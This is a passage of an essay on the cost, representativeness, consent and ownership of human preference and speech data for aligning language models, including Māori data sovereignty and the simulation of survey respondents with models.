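On average, PRISM's participants took 70 minutes, earned about £10.50 and supplied about 18 comparisons. In a dataset of PRISM's size, a group with 20% of the population but 2% of the data would need about 6,100 more comparisons to match its share of the population. That means recruiting 338 people and paying them about £3,500 in total. This is cheap, and it adds new people, while reweighting only gives more weight to the few already there. In a dataset as large as Community Alignment, the group would need about 52,500 more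 comparisons, which would cost between $95,000 and $300,000 at PRISM's pace and Community Alignment's wages.

Wages are only part of the cost, especially offline. Digital Watch's *New project expands AI access for African languages* reports a $2.2 million Gates Foundation grant to African Next Voices, or about $244 per recorded hour. The full cost per hour is higher because Meta also contributed. If interviewing the 338 people in person cost $244 per hour, the £3,500 job would cost about $96,000. A large AI company could easily afford this for dozens of groups, but a university might be able to afford only one.

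For a pretraining corpus of 5 trillion words with the same shares, the group would have to write 1.1 trillion more words. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates the cost of such work using deliberately low assumptions: people type 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median of 167 countries' minimum wages. On those assumptions, the missing text would cost about $2.4 billion and take more than 300,000 people a year of full-time typing. Real writing costs far more. Under the same assumptions, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, but its fifteenth edition actually cost $32 million.

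Developers can instead ask for text that already exists. Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, gathered 36 billion tokens of Dutch from openly licensed sources, partly by working with archives and other organisations. That is far more than anyone could commission, but it doesn't necessarily include text by the people who were missing. The works from the archives are at least 100 years old, and some of the other Dutch text was machine-translated from English and Spanish video transcripts.

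### Who takes part, and who asks the questions

Paid recruitment can still miss the communities a project needs to hear from. PRISM was meant to balance world regions, but according to Agarwal and colleagues, over 65% of its participants were white and more than 40% came from the United States and Britain. Most had already used a language model. Huang and colleagues screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because pilot participants had struggled with the task. That is understandable, but people who have avoided AI may well want different rules for it. Agarwal and colleagues could not find enough Prolific workers in Malaysia or Zimbabwe to judge their models.

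In a small language, a dataset can rely on a handful of people to represent all speakers. Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) lists 10 hours of Mbum, a language of Cameroon, from seven speakers reading 923 different sentences. The English collection in the same release has 99,724 speakers. Seven speakers may be enough to begin building a speech recogniser, but they would be too few for a survey of Mbum values. The Aya team similarly warned that, in some languages in its own data, a few contributors had written most of the entries.

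A subtler problem is that the material people are given may come from outside their community. Ali and colleagues asked Germans to judge scenarios from English-language test sets, and the sentences that Nigerians recorded for *NaijaS2ST* came from existing public collections. Even a perfectly translated question about gun control reveals little about a village where the serious dispute is over grazing land.

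Paid writers may also hand the work to AI. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West estimated that 33% to 46% of crowd workers used a language model when asked to summarise medical abstracts. The sample was only 44 workers, but the same group estimated a rate of about 30% in a later study. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder, for instance by blocking copy and paste, cut the rate roughly in half. The rates could well be higher now. A chatbot has less to do when workers choose between answers than when they write an essay, but workers can still ask one which answer to pick.

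Field projects have partial answers to all of these problems. Interviewing people aloud removes the need to read and write, and a local interviewer can see whether someone is consulting a phone. Local partners can reach people who will never join Prolific, though these partners may recruit their own friends first. Communities can also write the questions at low cost. The Kenyan project paid 8 cents for a text prompt and 12 cents for an image prompt, each in a local language with an English translation, so 1,000 text prompts cost about $80. In Community Alignment, participants wrote every prompt after the first in each conversation.

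### Consent, ownership and staying out

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, ran a competition in 2018 that collected about 310 hours of te reo Māori, the Māori language, from some 2,500 people in ten days. It used the recordings to build speech recognition and turned down an American company's offer to buy them. It shares data only under a licence that is based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, and requires any use to benefit Māori. In 2022, when OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on more than 1,300 hours of te reo from the web, people at Te Hiku asked who had given OpenAI the right to use those recordings.

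This dispute is about Indigenous data sovereignty, the principle that a people should control data about itself and its language. The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, call for Indigenous peoples to benefit collectively from such data and to have authority over it. Under ordinary research consent, however, participants sign only for their own words. Seven Mbum speakers can agree to share their voices, but it is far from obvious that they can consent for all Mbum speakers.

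Common Voice takes nearly the opposite approach. It releases most of its recordings into the public domain, so a company can use them without paying or asking permission, though it may not try to identify the speakers. This openness helps neglected languages because any student can build a tool with the data, but a community can't later withdraw its permission. Marivate and colleagues mention two newer licences, NOODL and Esethu, that are meant to combine openness with community control. Under NOODL, for example, users in Africa and other developing countries get easier terms, while richer users have to give something in return.

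It also matters who leads the collection, but an institution can lead it without controlling it. HapaKenya's *Google WAXAL project adds new AI speech dataset for 21 African languages* (2026) describes Google's project as built on "local sovereignty" because African institutions led the collection. But Google paid for it, and a university that depends on a funder may find it hard to refuse the next request. Kirk and colleagues make a related criticism of their own field, that people whose feedback makes models successful rarely share in the profits.

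A community may also prefer not to contribute, perhaps because some of its knowledge is sacred or because better language technology would make surveillance easier. Respecting that choice leaves a coverage error in place, and a developer should report the gap instead of filling it with a guess. But if elders decide that nobody may contribute, they also silence the members who disagree with them, who may be the people outsiders hear from least.

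### Simulating the missing people

Simulating a Zimbabwean farmer with a language model costs a fraction of a cent, which makes simulation attractive where recruitment is hard. In some of the best tests of this approach, Agarwal and colleagues found that just telling a model the user's country moved its answers only 1.4% to 6.3% closer to that country's cultural profile, too little to distinguish from chance.

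The researchers built their own dataset, PLURAL, from the Integrated Values Survey, in which trained interviewers questioned 156,658 people in 92 countries, mostly face to face. They took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries and had language models turn their answers into dilemmas, each with a reply the person would presumably prefer and one they would not. Training on these dilemmas moved a model 15.7% closer to Japan's profile and 27.7% closer to India's. To check that the survey answers caused the improvement, the researchers made a second Indian dataset the same way from invented personas. With equal amounts of data, the personas improved the match with India's profile by 7.0% and the real answers improved it by 18.1%.

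In 72% of comparisons, Indian evaluators judged the PLURAL model's answer more typical of Indian values than the original model's. The figure was 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the Brazilian result could be chance. Indians also preferred the PLURAL model's answer to that of the model trained on Community Alignment 62% of the time, so simulated ratings based on a good survey can beat ratings that people gave directly. The test exaggerates the difference because it used the 36 dilemmas on which the models' scores differed most. The evaluators were also mostly young and male.

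The survey ran from 2017 to 2022, so most of its answers predate ChatGPT, and a developer who wants to keep the cutoff could use them without adding any web text from later years. However, the dilemmas are AI-written, and the answers cover only the topics included in the survey.

Simulation also makes people too alike. The models trained for different countries kept about 18% of the variation between those countries' real profiles. A simpler training method, fine-tuning on the preferred replies alone, kept 30%, so part of the loss comes from the training method rather than the data. The "digital twins" of Americans were also badly wrong about some groups. A developer can measure such errors only by asking real members of the group, and simulation was supposed to avoid that expense.

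It makes sense to commission a modest survey first, then use a model to turn the answers into training examples and have members of the group check a sample. This approach would not suit a community that has refused to take part. A model could still imitate its members using old books and other people's descriptions, and users would have no way of knowing that the community had refused.
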